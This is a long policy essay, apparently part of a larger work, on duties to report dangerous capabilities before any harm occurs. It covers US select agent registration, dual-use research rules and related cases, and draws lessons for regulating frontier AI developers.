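# Reporting dangerous capabilities before harm: what biosecurity, chemical arms control and export controls offer AI law

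## What it means to report a capability before any harm

Capability-based notification is a duty to tell an authority what an organism, chemical plant, product, experiment or computer program could do, before any harm or misuse has occurred. Four older bodies of law contain such duties. US laboratories that hold select agents, a set of dangerous pathogens and toxins, must register with the federal government. US policies on dual-use research have required scientists and their institutions to identify experiments whose results someone could use to cause serious harm. The Chemical Weapons Convention obliges its member states to declare plants that make certain chemicals or could make them. US export controls leave exporters to work out a product's legal category, and so whether it needs a licence. Legislators have recently begun to write comparable duties for the companies that build the most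 capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems.

People often confuse capability-based notification with incident reporting, near-miss reporting and licensing, which are more familiar. A laboratory can be subject to all four because of the same vial.

### One laboratory, four duties

Suppose the laboratory keeps a vial of plague bacteria in a freezer. The US regulation *Select Agents and Toxins* (eCFR, 2005) lists the bacterium as one of the agents that could seriously threaten public health and safety.

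Under a bioterrorism law that President Bush signed in June 2002, every facility with an agent on the US health department's list had until 10 September to notify the department. Facilities had to report possession even if nothing had been lost, spilled or stolen. The *FAQ for Select Agent Regulation (42 CFR 73)*, from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, describes this notification as a one-time process, separate from the registration that came after it.

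If a technician loses the keycard to the freezer room but a count finds every vial in place, the laboratory has had a near miss. Under the security provisions in the eCFR, staff must immediately report a lost key or card to the laboratory's Responsible Official, the person who answers for its compliance. Those provisions do not require the laboratory to tell the government.

Fewer incidents count as near misses than it might seem, however. If the vial itself disappears and turns up an hour later behind another rack, the laboratory must still report a loss, even though it has recovered the material. The Federal Select Agent Program's instructions for the official form, the *APHIS CDC Form 3 Guidance Document*, give "1 hour" as a sample answer to the question of how long the material was missing.

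Reporting that loss is incident reporting. The laboratory must immediately notify law enforcement and either CDC or its counterpart in the Department of Agriculture, and send a full form within seven days. *Entities’ Experiences and Perceptions of Reporting the Theft, Loss, or Release* (2018), a study by the health department's inspector general (HHS OIG), gives the working definition of a loss as a failure to account for an agent, and adds that a laboratory should report even when it is unsure whether anything happened.

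Licensing is different again, because an applicant must wait for the government's answer and may be refused, whereas a laboratory that only has to notify may carry on once it has sent its report. Under the current text in eCFR, nobody may possess, use or transfer a select agent without a certificate of registration, apart from some exempt cases such as diagnostic laboratories. The certificate covers one location, named agents and named activities, and it lasts at most three years. A few kinds of experiment also need separate written approval. Select agent registration therefore lets the government both learn who holds which agents and refuse permission.

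Writers on AI disagree about whether a near miss is an incident. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, count as incidents both events that caused harm and events that could have caused it but did not. They reserve "hazard" for a condition of the system that exists before any event. Perset and Aranda (2024), in *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms*, written for the OECD, reserve "incident" for actual harm and class near misses as hazards, together with anything else that "could plausibly lead to" an incident. If a vial is lost from the freezer and infects nobody, the loss is a near miss for Wei and Heim, a hazard for Perset and Aranda, and a reportable loss for the CDC. These labels matter less than what triggers the duty to report. Incident and near-miss reporting is triggered by an event, while capability-based notification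 is triggered by a state of affairs that may have existed for years.

### Registration, declaration, self-classification and attestation

Laws collect information about capabilities in several legal forms, and a single regime often mixes them.

In a registration system, the holder registers with an authority and keeps its entry current. A registered US laboratory, for example, must apply to amend its certificate before it adds an agent or replaces its Responsible Official. A declaration is a periodic statement of a party's facilities and activities, made to an authority that may check it. The party need not be requesting anything from the authority.

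In self-classification, the regulated party itself decides which legal category its item or activity falls into. The decision may lead to a report or a licence application. It may also lead to neither if the party concludes that no duty applies, and then the authority may never learn that the party considered the question.

A negative attestation is a signed statement that an activity does not fall into the reportable category. It closes part of the gap that self-classification leaves, because a party that decides its activity is not covered has to put that conclusion in writing under someone's name.

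The select agent rule is mainly a registration system, but it includes small-scale versions of both devices. Toxins fall outside most of its requirements if the total under one researcher's control never exceeds a stated amount, and the laboratory calculates that total itself. Material that once contained a live agent also falls outside them if staff have inactivated it by a validated procedure and confirmed the result by test. The lead researcher must then sign a certificate with the date and the method, and a copy must accompany the material whenever it moves. The certificate is in substance a negative attestation to whoever receives the material next.

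### Seven questions

Seven questions are enough to describe any duty of this kind and to compare it with another.

1. What triggers the duty? The trigger is the fact that brings the duty into force, such as possession of a listed agent, a quantity produced, or a test result.
2. Who owes it? The answer may be an individual researcher, an institution, a company or, under a treaty, a state that must first collect the information from its own industry.
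3. Who classifies? An authority can publish a list and leave the holder to compare its stock with it, or the holder can judge its own case against a general description.
4. Who receives the report? The recipient may be a health agency, a trade ministry, an international body, or only an official inside the same institution.
5. When is it due? Some duties fall before an activity starts, some on a fixed date each year, and some within hours or days of a discovery.
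6. How does anyone check it? Inspectors may visit, auditors may read records, or the authority may have to take the report on trust.
7. What follows from it? The authority may file the report, ask for more, impose conditions, or forbid the activity.

Wei and Heim also arrive at seven headings, from a review of incident reporting in nine US industries that include nuclear power, aviation and pesticides. Their headings are the policy goal, the actors who send and receive reports, the type of incident, how far the risk has materialised, whether reporting is mandatory, whether reporters stay anonymous, and what the recipient does afterwards. The two lists overlap considerably, but theirs does not include who classifies, and for capabilities most of the other questions may depend on that.

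They also find that few systems try both to learn from reports and to use them to punish. The two aims call for opposite designs, they explain, because people who expect a fine are slow to volunteer information. Mandatory notification eases this conflict but does not remove it.

### The case for reporting early

Incident reporting works best where incidents are common and mostly survivable, as with collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft. Wei and Heim cite a study which estimated that 91% of these collisions reached the Federal Aviation Administration's reporting systems, so regulators have many cases to learn from. They cannot learn this way when the first incident is itself a disaster.

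Waiting for an incident is dangerous when the harm may spread faster than an authority can respond, may be very large, or may be impossible to undo. The criteria for the select agent list are roughly similar. According to CDC, the health secretary had to consider the effect of exposure on human health, how contagious the agent is or how potent the toxin, and whether effective treatments and vaccines exist. If an agent is dangerous by all of these criteria, the first incident report would come too late to be of much use.

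A government does not know what is in a laboratory's freezer unless somebody tells it. Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, make the same argument about AI companies, which have far better access than officials to information about their own systems. Their example of regulators caught off guard is the early drafts of the European Union's AI Act, which did not address foundation models, the general-purpose models on which most current AI products run. They also point to the AI Incident Database, a public collection that held more than 2,000 reports when they wrote. It covered tangible harms from systems already in use, but did not track anticipated risks, vulnerabilities or near misses. They suggest that if a government learned early about a new biological or cyber capability, its own experts could propose further tests or safeguards.

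Incident records are also hard to interpret when they are empty, because an institution that reports nothing may have had no incidents or may have failed to report them. HHS OIG had found earlier that 201 of 275 institutions in the select agent programme reported no theft, loss or release between 2013 and 2015, and CDC worried that some of them were underreporting. When the inspector general then surveyed 21 institutions, ten named actual or potential obstacles to reporting, and eight of those ten mentioned fear of negative consequences. The survey found no evidence that any of the 21 was hiding events, but the sample was small and hand-picked, and nobody verified the answers. An institution has much less reason to fear reporting that it holds a vial, because it isn't admitting a mistake.

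Incident reporting is still useful. Wei and Heim note that checks before release may not prevent every AI incident, and that a system's abilities can emerge unexpectedly once people are using it. Unlike incident reporting, early notification also burdens every holder, including the great majority who will never harm anyone.

### The AI terms

A *model* is a program that developers produce by training a computer system on large amounts of data. It takes an input, such as a question, and computes an output. Its *weights* are the numbers set during training, often many billions of them. Anyone with a copy of the weights and suitable hardware can run the model, so the weights are the closest AI equivalent of the vial, except that a thief can copy them and leave the original in place. *Training compute* is the number of arithmetic operations used in training, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations).

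A *capability evaluation* is a test of what a model can do, including what it could do for a malicious user. A *frontier developer* is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose models, and statutes define the term by training compute, revenue or both.

Compute became a legal threshold early because people can count it. Kolt and colleagues describe a since-revoked executive order by President Biden, whose reporting duties applied at first to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The threshold was a thousand times lower, 10²³, for models trained mainly on genetic sequence data. A developer can estimate a model's training compute before training begins, but compute is only a proxy for capability. The lower threshold for genetic data already reflects a judgment that a small model of that kind could be as worrying as a much larger general one.

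### A judgement about what could happen

A capability, unlike an incident, has no time or place to report. Reporting one means making a judgement about what could happen if someone with certain skills, materials and intentions tried to use the model, and reasonable people with the same facts can disagree about that. Perset and Aranda describe risk as a function of an event's probability and the severity of its consequences. Two experts may agree on how severe an engineered outbreak would be but differ by a factor of a hundred on how much a given model raises its probability.

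The select agent regime deals with this by having the government make the judgement once, in advance, for everybody. CDC drew up the 2002 list with advice from scientists representing 21 federal bodies, and the government published a draft for comment. Most laboratories now usually need only check whether they hold anything on the list, which is a question of fact. Some cases still require judgement. For example, a laboratory may apply to have a weakened strain excluded, and the strain comes back under the rule if anyone restores its virulence.

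The judgement is harder to make in advance for AI, because developers discover a new model's abilities partly by testing it. Kolt and colleagues list evidence of dangerous capabilities as a category of information separate from incidents and near misses. They ask whether a date or a capability threshold should trigger disclosure, and concede that the threshold may be harder to define. They also note that a legal duty to disclose the results of safety tests may deter some developers from testing rigorously. A developer that runs no tests has no results to report, whereas a laboratory that stores plague has it whether or not anyone checks.

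Events can also be hard to define and confirm. Wei and Heim found no consensus definition of an AI "incident" as of July 2025, and laboratories file loss reports for vials that were only miscounted. Still, a second count can usually settle whether a vial is missing. A claim that a model could help someone cause an outbreak may never be settled, because a year without an outbreak is what one would expect whether the model is harmless or is dangerous but not yet misused.

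## Select agents: registering possession of listed pathogens and toxins

The US rules on select agents began as a check on shipments. In 1995 Larry Wayne Harris, an Ohio microbiologist with links to white supremacist groups, bought plague bacteria by mail from a culture collection. No federal law forbade him to own them, so prosecutors charged him with fraud over false statements in his order. Congress responded with the Antiterrorism and Effective Death Penalty Act of 1996, which told the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) to list dangerous agents and regulate their transfer. Laboratories then had to register before they sent or received anything on the list. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2007), individuals who broke the rules faced a fine of up to $250,000, a year in jail or both, and organisations faced a fine of up to $500,000 per event. A false statement on the forms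 could bring five years in prison.

Before June 2002, a laboratory that already had a listed agent and never shipped it had nothing to report. In autumn 2001 somebody posted anthrax spores to news organisations and two US senators. Five people died, 17 more fell ill, and investigators had no complete list of the laboratories that held the bacterium. The Bioterrorism Act of June 2002 made possession itself reportable. HHS's *Possession, Use, and Transfer of Select Agents and Toxins* (2002), an interim rule of 13 December, put the new duties into effect, and HHS's *Possession, Use, and Transfer of Select Agents and Toxins* (2005) replaced it as the final rule.

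A register might not have prevented the letters. The FBI concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, who worked with anthrax at an Army laboratory and died in 2008 before any trial. A National Academies panel later found that the genetic evidence alone could not prove where the spores came from. But if the FBI was right, the culprit had authorised access, and a register of laboratories would only have helped investigators decide where to start looking. The current system also includes vetting of the people inside each laboratory.

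### How an agent gets on the list

HHS lists agents that threaten people, and the Department of Agriculture (USDA) lists those that threaten crops and livestock. Both departments regulate "overlap" agents, such as anthrax, that threaten both people and animals. The HHS rule is 42 CFR 73. USDA has one rule for plant agents, 7 CFR 331, and one for animal agents, 9 CFR 121. The rules have parallel sections. In the plant rule, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Possession, Use, and Transfer of Select Agents and Toxins*, section 7 covers registration and section 9 covers the Responsible Official, as in the HHS rule. CDC and USDA's Animal and Plant Health Inspection Service (APHIS) administer all three rules as the Federal Select Agent Program.

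In August 2026, the HHS list in the eCFR had 36 entries and the overlap list had eight. The health secretary must review the HHS list at least every two years. CDC's *Possession, Use, and Transfer of Select Agents and Toxins* (2024), the proposal that led to the latest revision, shows how the agency applies the statute's broad criteria. CDC assessed each agent on 15 considerations, including how stable it is in air, how easily someone could produce or genetically alter it, how many patients die, and how much an outbreak would burden hospitals.

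Three species of *Brucella*, bacteria that infect livestock and sometimes people, did not meet the standard. CDC noted that they usually kill only 1–2% of the people they infect even without treatment, rarely spread from person to person, and can be treated with antibiotics. The United States had developed one of the three as a weapon in the 1950s, but a commenter pointed out that researchers have since identified many pathogens that are more potent. The departments published their final rules on 17 December 2024. According to the Federal Select Agent Program's *Changes to the Select Agent and Toxin List*, the rules removed five agents, effective 16 January 2025: the three *Brucella* species, African horse sickness virus and a plant pathogen.

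The "biennial" review can take much longer than two years. CDC asked for comments on removing *Brucella* in March 2020, nearly five years before the removal took effect. In its parallel rule in the Federal Register (2024), USDA counts the two years from the end of one review to the start of the next, so a slow review does not cause the agency to miss the deadline.

Some listed agents, called Tier 1, carry extra duties. A 2010 executive order required HHS to designate this subset, which presents the greatest risk of deliberate misuse with the potential for mass casualties or devastating effects on the economy, infrastructure or public confidence. The 2024 revision added Nipah virus to Tier 1. The virus can spread between people and has killed an estimated 40–100% of patients. CDC had also proposed removing botulism-causing bacteria from Tier 1 and keeping only their toxin, reasoning that the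 bacteria themselves do not normally cause disease, but the final rule kept both.

A researcher may hold up to 1 milligram of botulinum neurotoxin without registering, but up to 10,000 milligrams of T-2 toxin, a fungal poison. CDC bases these limits on each toxin's potency and on attack scenarios that the Department of Homeland Security modelled. In the latest revision, it doubled the limit for conotoxins, which come from marine snails, because their potency resembled that of toxins with much higher limits. Even below the limit, a researcher must check and record who a recipient is and why they need the toxin before transferring any, and must report suspicious activity to CDC.

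### What registration requires

A laboratory applies to CDC or APHIS for registration on a form that sets out its agents, work, rooms and staff. The laboratory names a Responsible Official, who must be physically present at the site, have authority to act for the institution, and make sure every registered room is inspected each year. CDC or APHIS may inspect the premises before issuing a certificate, and without notice at any time afterwards. Registration for an agent brings all the duties even if the laboratory holds none of it, since the certificate allows the laboratory to acquire the agent at any time.

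Each person who could get hold of an agent needs government approval, even if they never handle it. The FBI carries out a security risk assessment on behalf of the Attorney General. The government must refuse anyone with, for example, a serious criminal conviction, and may refuse anyone reasonably suspected of involvement with terrorism. Approval lasts at most three years. Laboratories with Tier 1 agents must also assess each person's suitability themselves and keep it under review, partly by having colleagues report concerns about one another. These suitability checks are the part of the system most directly relevant to a case like that of Ivins.

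Three kinds of experiment need separate approval: giving a listed agent resistance to a drug where this could compromise control of the disease, making DNA with the genes for certain extremely potent toxins, and combining the viruses behind SARS and COVID-19 in specified ways. The laboratory also needs approval to keep the products of such an experiment.

Transfers were the first activity the system regulated and are still the most closely tracked. The sender and recipient normally both need certificates covering the agent, and CDC or APHIS must authorise each shipment in advance. The authorisation lapses after 30 days. The recipient must confirm arrival within two business days and report any package that is more than 48 hours late. Tracking transfers this way keeps the register of who holds each agent up to date.

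The government can refuse, suspend or revoke a registration. A laboratory that loses its registration must immediately stop work, secure its stocks and follow instructions on what to do with them, even if it appeals. The HHS inspector general can impose civil fines, and knowingly possessing a listed pathogen or toxin without registration is a federal crime that carries up to five years in prison.

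The Federal Select Agent Program had 230 registered entities in 2024, according to its annual report, published in September 2025. Academic institutions made up 36% of them and companies 17%, and 52% of all entities were registered for Tier 1 agents. CDC and APHIS carried out 196 inspections that year, 53 of them jointly. They had 8,902 active personal risk assessments on file and denied access to 18 people. They did not suspend or revoke any registrations, but they referred 14 security matters to the FBI and one entity to APHIS's enforcement branch. The program's separate summary for 2025 lists 164 final inspection reports, which took an average of 19 business days to issue.

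In 2024, laboratories reported no thefts, nine losses and 273 releases. The programme attributed eight of the losses to record-keeping, and the laboratory recovered the missing material in the other case. None of the releases caused illness, death or spread beyond the laboratory. A "release" includes any escape from primary containment, such as a safety cabinet, and any incident that exposes a worker, so most of the 273 would ordinarily be called near misses. The totals are weak evidence of how dangerous the laboratories are, but they show that registered laboratories report many small events.

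### A laboratory that did not expect to find anything

Most hospital laboratories never register, because they don't plan to work with select agents. If one of them tests a sample from a feverish patient and identifies *Francisella tularensis*, the bacterium that causes tularaemia, it now possesses a Tier 1 agent without a certificate. Diagnostic laboratories are exempt if they follow a short notification procedure.

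The laboratory must immediately telephone, fax or email CDC or APHIS. It must also tell whoever supplied the specimen, usually the patient's doctor, and any state or local authority that other laws require it to inform. It must submit Form 4, a written report of what it found and what happened to the material, within seven calendar days of the identification, and keep a copy for three years.

The laboratory has the same seven days to destroy the culture on site by a recognised method or, with authorisation, transfer it to a registered laboratory. Until then it must keep the culture secure and report any theft, loss or release. It must destroy or transfer further specimens from the same patient within seven days of the end of the patient's care. If it wants to keep the culture for research, the exemption no longer applies and it needs a certificate.

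The deadlines differ for other discoveries and events:

| What happens | First report | Written form |
|---|---|---|
| A diagnostic laboratory identifies *F. tularensis* | Immediately | Form 4 within 7 days |
| A diagnostic laboratory identifies the Q fever bacterium, which is not in Tier 1 | No separate immediate deadline | Form 4 within 7 days |
| A laboratory identifies an agent in a sample sent to test its competence | None | Form 4 within 90 days of receipt |
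| A registered laboratory receives a shipment | None | Form 2 within 2 business days |
| Anyone discovers a theft, loss or release | Immediately | Form 3 within 7 days |

The reporting period begins when the laboratory identifies the agent, even if the patient's sample arrived days earlier, because the laboratory cannot report an agent it has not yet identified. The rule also allows less stringent reporting in extraordinary circumstances such as a widespread outbreak, when thousands of identical reports would not be useful.

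The example also shows a small drafting fault. The rule names each agent that requires immediate notice instead of covering all of Tier 1, so whoever updates Tier 1 has to remember to update the lists that depend on it. Nipah virus joined Tier 1 in January 2025, but in August 2026 the provisions on immediate notice still did not mention it. On the text alone, a hospital that identified Nipah would have seven days to file a federal form, although state law or ordinary prudence would surely lead it to phone sooner.

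### Forgotten vials, live spores and an unregistered laboratory

In July 2014, government scientists preparing to move a laboratory on the National Institutes of Health (NIH) campus in Bethesda found vials labelled "variola", the smallpox virus, in a cardboard box in a cold storage room. The vials probably dated from the 1950s. CDC tested them and found live virus in two. By international agreement, only two laboratories may hold smallpox virus, one in Atlanta and one in Siberia. The Food and Drug Administration had run the Bethesda laboratory since 1972, and its staff had not declared the virus because they did not know it was there.

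The box was an extreme case of a common problem. CDC wrote in its 2024 proposal that it had received at least 100 reports since 2003 from institutions that "discovered" agents they had not registered. Many vials belonged to scientists who had left without handing over their samples. Others were labeled with obsolete names, or came from work that had ended decades before the rules existed.

An institution that finds an unregistered vial of a listed agent is in an awkward position, because unregistered possession is itself a violation. CDC proposed requiring anyone who finds an unregistered agent to report it immediately on a dedicated form, but left this out of the December 2024 rule, which dealt only with the list. According to the summary that FR Tracker reproduces, the rule deferred the other proposals to "a separate regulatory action". CDC reopened the matter on 8 September 2026 and will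 take comments on the new form until 9 November, according to *Centers for Disease Control and Prevention Proposes Enhanced Reporting* (2026), a summary by the training company Learn Laws. Laboratories have so far reported discoveries on the form for thefts, losses and releases, which fits them poorly. A standard form would help CDC learn how vials go astray, but it would not remove the fear of a penalty.

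Registration failed differently at Dugway Proving Ground, an Army site in Utah that had registered its anthrax. For more than a decade, Dugway irradiated batches of spores to kill them and sent them out for research and for testing detection equipment. In May 2015 a private laboratory in Maryland grew live bacteria from one of these samples and alerted CDC. The Defense Department traced shipments to nearly 200 laboratories, in every US state and several other countries. The rule does not cover dead spores, so once Dugway itself had concluded that the spores were dead, it did not need permission for each transfer and the recipients did not need to register.

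HHS tightened the rules on that conclusion in 2017, when it introduced the signed inactivation certificates described earlier. The Responsible Official must also investigate every failure to kill an agent, and report it immediately if the cause remains unknown or the material has already moved elsewhere. Laboratories still classify their own material, but they now have to show their evidence and notify the government of some of their errors.

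An unlicensed laboratory in Reedley, California, operated outside the select agent system. In December 2022 a city code enforcement officer found it after noticing a garden hose running through the wall of a supposedly vacant warehouse. The laboratory belonged to a company that sold medical test kits, and it held nearly 1,000 mice and refrigerators full of biological samples. CDC inspectors relied on the labels, which named at least 20 infectious agents, and reported finding no select agents. A House of Representatives committee investigated and criticised CDC for declining to test the samples, many of which had coded labels or none. City officials had also found a freezer labelled "Ebola", but the committee could not establish what had been in it because the city had by then destroyed the material.

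Federal prosecutors charged the operator, Jia Bei Zhu, with selling misbranded medical devices and making false statements, but not with a select agent offence. At the end of January 2026, police and FBI agents searched a house in Las Vegas that they linked to Zhu and took vials and other samples for testing.

If CDC read the labels correctly, the select agent rules did not fail at Reedley, because a privately funded laboratory may hold most human pathogens without telling the federal government. If the labels were wrong, inspectors had the power to inspect the laboratory but did not know there was anything to inspect. Either way, a local official found it by chance. A register lists only institutions willing to register, so the government needs other sources, such as suppliers, neighbours or whistleblowers, to find the rest.

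### Names, sequences and functions

A list of names works well for organisms that biologists have already separated and labelled, though the names still change. Virologists now divide the genus *Ebolavirus* into six species, one of which is called Ebola virus, but the US list had used "Ebola virus" for all of them. The latest revision replaces that with the genus name and adds a footnote directing readers to a website for current terms.

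Genetic engineering creates a harder problem, because a laboratory can alter a listed virus step by step until it resembles a harmless relative, or do the reverse. Lawmakers have to define where the listed agent begins. When Congress made unauthorised possession of smallpox virus a separate crime in 2004, it defined the virus to include derivatives with more than 85% of its gene sequence. Two years later, the government's own biosecurity advisers objected that this definition could cover related viruses, including the one doctors use as the smallpox vaccine.

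Companies can also make DNA to order from a sequence in a computer file, so a customer might obtain the DNA needed to make a virus without handling a listed organism. NIH asked the National Research Council whether the government could define select agents by their genetic sequence instead of their name. The council's 2010 report, *Sequence-Based Classification of Select Agents*, concluded that the government could not base a definition on predicting from an unfamiliar organism's sequence whether it would be dangerous, because nobody could do this reliably, then or in the foreseeable future. Whether a microbe causes disease or spreads depends on many genes acting together, on the host and on the environment.

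The committee thought a more limited approach was feasible. Experts could collect the known sequences of each listed agent and its close relatives, and use them to decide whether a new sequence counts as that agent. This would make the classification clearer for synthesis companies and laboratories, but they could not use it to determine whether an organism unlike anything on the list is dangerous. For sequences that might be worrying but fall outside the legal definition, the committee suggested a separate "yellow flag" system to prompt a closer look without the penalties of the select agent rules.

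The current rule still lists agents and toxins by name, but it no longer relies only on names. It covers genetically modified forms of every listed agent. It also covers DNA or RNA that can produce an infectious form of a listed virus, and genetic material that encodes the toxic form of a listed toxin if a cell or laboratory system can express it. These tests depend partly on what the material can do. The entry for conotoxins is a sequence formula with some fixed positions and some that may vary, so it covers variants that nobody has named. Since 2021 the list has also included hybrids made by deliberately adding the SARS virus's virulence factors to the COVID-19 virus.

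That last entry shows the limits of listing agents. HHS had to foresee that particular combination, and an equally worrying hybrid of two other viruses would not be covered unless one of them was already on the list. Defining agents by sequence has a similar weakness, because proteins with quite different sequences can have the same function. In 2025 Wittmann and colleagues, in *Strengthening Nucleic Acid Biosecurity Screening Against Generative Protein Design Tools*, used AI to redesign dozens of harmful proteins on a computer and ran the results through the software that synthesis companies use to screen orders. Some of the programs missed many of the redesigned versions. After updates they caught about 97% of those most likely to work, though the researchers only predicted which would work and did not make the proteins.

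A purely functional rule would close these gaps in principle, but it would give up the list's main advantage, which is that compliance is easy to check. A laboratory manager can compare a freezer inventory with 44 entries in an afternoon. Under a functional rule, the same manager would have to judge whether an unfamiliar construct could cause severe disease. The 2010 committee thought nobody could make that judgement from the sequence, and the alternative is to run experiments that might themselves be dangerous. Later US research policies took on part of that difficulty because they required judgements about the outcomes of experiments.

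### Whether registration drove researchers away

Scientists worried about the cost from the beginning. In *Sweeping controls on select agents*, Brickley reported estimates that the 2002 rule would affect more than 1,500 institutions and cost each between $23,400 and $730,400 in the following year. The programme had only 230 registrants in 2024. The first estimate may have been too high, some laboratories will have stayed below the toxin limits, and later reviews have shortened the list, so the difference is not a count of laboratories that gave up.

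Publication records are better evidence. *Effects of the USA PATRIOT Act and the 2002 Bioterrorism Preparedness Act on Select Agent Research in the United States* (Dias, Reyes-Gonzalez, Veloso and colleagues, 2010) compared papers on anthrax and Ebola virus with papers on a bacterium outside the regulations. After 2002 the number of anthrax and Ebola papers and authors grew, and more institutions worked together. Research did not become concentrated in a few large centres, as some had feared it would. But authors entered and left the field faster than in the comparison group, and the cost of a paper in research funding rose roughly two- to fivefold.

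Biodefence funding rose sharply after the anthrax letters, so the growth in papers does not show that the rules were harmless. Without them, the same money might have produced far more papers. But sudden increases in funding often go to buildings, equipment and vaccine development, which yield few papers at first. The study is therefore good evidence that select agent research became much more expensive, but weaker evidence that registration was the main reason.

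The government has accepted part of the criticism. In the 2010 order that created Tier 1 (text on CustomsMobile), it acknowledged that the cost and complexity of compliance "could discourage research or other legitimate activities". It intended the tiers to concentrate the heaviest security where the risk was greatest. When *Brucella* came off the list, APHIS (2024) said that removing regulatory barriers would "greatly advance research on vaccines and diagnostics". Of the 335 comments on CDC's 2020 notice, 286 had asked for one species, *Brucella abortus*, to be removed so that researchers could develop better livestock vaccines. These commenters had an interest in the outcome, but their complaint was specific, and APHIS in effect agreed with it.

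CDC has been more cautious about treating the burden on research as a reason to change the list. None of its 15 considerations concerns the burden on laboratories. Opponents of adding four rodent-borne hantaviruses warned of crowded laboratories and delayed vaccines. CDC decided not to add the viruses, but on the biological grounds that they hardly ever spread between people and are difficult to grow. It also refused requests to relax the inventory rules for botulism research, saying that a registered laboratory must meet every requirement for the agents on its certificate.

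Delisting also has a drawback, as the few opponents of the *Brucella* change pointed out. One commenter wrote that *Brucella* causes more of the laboratory-acquired infections that clinical laboratories report to public health laboratories than any other organism, and that hospitals would probably stop reporting exposures once the law no longer required it. CDC replied that doctors readily recognise and treat the illness.

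## Dual-use research rules, 2012 to 2025: listed agents combined with listed experiments

The government knows from select agent registration which dangerous organisms a laboratory may hold. Between 2012 and 2025, a second set of US policies dealt with what scientists might learn or make by experimenting on such organisms. Researchers and their institutions had to predict an experiment's results, judge whether someone could misuse them, and report to the federal agency funding the work.

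### The Fink Report and the bird flu papers

The idea goes back to *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism* (2004), a National Research Council report that biologists call the Fink Report, after the geneticist who led the committee. In 2001, Australian researchers had altered a mousepox virus and were surprised to find that it killed vaccinated mice. Others feared that terrorists could use the same techniques on smallpox, according to *High Risk Research* (2026), a report by GAO, the audit agency of the US Congress. The Fink committee named seven kinds of "experiments of concern", such as making a vaccine ineffective or a pathogen easier to transmit, and recommended that experts review such experiments before they began.

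The government then set up the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a panel of outside experts. The board helped establish the label "dual-use research of concern" (DURC), as Gillum, Knight and Vogel recount in *Understanding biosafety practitioner perspectives* (2025). But federal funders had no common duty to look for such research until two papers caused a public dispute in 2011.

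Two NIH-funded teams had altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could spread between mammals. Natural H5N1 rarely passes from one person to another, but the estimated death rate among people who caught it was about 60%, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research with Pathogens* (2025). In December 2011 the NSABB advised *Science* and *Nature* to publish the teams' papers without the details that would let others repeat the work. It reversed this advice in March 2012 after reading revised versions, and both journals published the papers in full.

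By the time the board saw the papers, the experiments were over and other scientists had heard about the results at a conference. The government could ask two journals to hold back, but it was too late to ask for safer experiments. The first DURC policy, which the White House released on 29 March 2012, aimed to raise safety questions earlier.

### Fifteen agents and seven effects

The 2012 policy told federal agencies to search through the research they funded. A second policy, of September 2014, gave universities and other institutions the first part of that job, starting a year later. Both policies used the same two lists. One named 15 agents and toxins, all of them select agents, including anthrax, plague, Ebola virus, highly pathogenic bird flu and botulinum neurotoxin. The other named seven effects that an experiment might have:

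- making the agent or toxin more harmful
- defeating immunity or a vaccine against it
- making it resist treatment or escape detection
- making it more stable, more transmissible or easier to spread
- changing which species or tissues it can infect
- making a population more susceptible to it
- re-creating a listed agent that is extinct or eradicated

A project needed full review only if it involved a listed agent and a listed type of experiment. Even then, it counted as dual-use research of concern (DURC) only if one could reasonably expect it to yield knowledge, products or technologies that someone could directly misapply to threaten public health, safety or national security. Checking the experiment's effects requires a forecast, which checking the agent does not, and deciding about misuse requires judging what other people could do with the results.

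Suppose the laboratory with the vial of plague wants to compare the genes of old strains. Plague is on the agent list, but the study is unlikely to have any of the seven effects, so the review ends inside the university. If a researcher instead wants to study how the bacterium might become resistant to a treatment, the project matches both lists. The university must then decide whether the results would be dangerous if misused.

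The lead researcher made the first assessment and sent it to an institutional review entity, a committee the university had to set up, though many universities used their existing biosafety committee. The committee checked the researcher's view of the seven effects and made the decision about misuse.

| Step under the 2014 policy | Who took it | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Refer work with a listed agent and assess the seven effects | Lead researcher | As soon as the work involved the agent |
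| Confirm the effects and decide whether the work is DURC | Institutional review entity | None fixed |
| Tell the funder the result | Institution | 30 days after the review |
| Send the funder a draft mitigation plan | Institution | 90 days after a decision that the work is DURC |
| Reply to the draft, then settle the plan | Funder | 30 days and 60 days after receiving it |
| Review the plan | Institutional review entity | At least once a year |

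Institutions had to tell the funder about every project that matched both lists, even if the committee had decided that it was not DURC. They therefore had to put some of their negative decisions in writing. They did not have to report a project with a listed agent if the researcher and the committee agreed that it would have none of the seven effects.

A mitigation plan set out the risks and what the institution would do about them. GAO's examples from government laboratories include changing the experiment's design, adding safety or security measures, and testing whether existing medicines still work. A plan could also cover how the researchers would communicate their results, which had been the issue in the 2011 dispute.

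The policies were conditions of funding, and Congress never made them law. An institution that ignored them risked losing federal money, including money for other life sciences projects. If it took any federal money for life sciences, it had to review all its work with the 15 agents, including privately funded work. The policies did not apply to companies with no federal funding.

Funding agencies reported twice a year to the president's adviser on homeland security. They had to state how many projects involved a listed agent, how many might produce one of the seven effects, and how many met the definition of DURC, with a summary of the risks and plans. NIH told GAO that between December 2017 and June 2024 it supported roughly 200 to 300 proposals and projects with listed agents each year. Many of these lasted several years, so the annual figures overlap.

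### Enhanced pandemic pathogens and four reviews

A few weeks after the 2014 policy, the White House paused funding for experiments that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful, or better able to spread through the air between mammals. Several accidents in government laboratories had caused alarm that summer, including the discovery of the smallpox vials in Bethesda. NIH identified 21 projects or awards with experiments covered by the pause, according to GAO's *Public Health Preparedness* (2023), though it later let some of them continue.

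In 2016 the NSABB concluded that only a small part of this research was risky enough to need extra review. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) recommended a review process to federal departments in January 2017, and that December HHS adopted one, called Potential Pandemic Pathogen Care and Oversight (P3CO). The Congressional Research Service found that no other department had adopted one.

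P3CO had no list of agents. It applied to research reasonably expected to create, transfer or use an "enhanced potential pandemic pathogen". The term meant a pathogen that was likely to spread widely and uncontrollably among people, was likely to cause serious illness or death, and had been made more transmissible or virulent. The framework excluded viruses found in nature, however dangerous, as well as disease surveillance and the development of vaccine strains.

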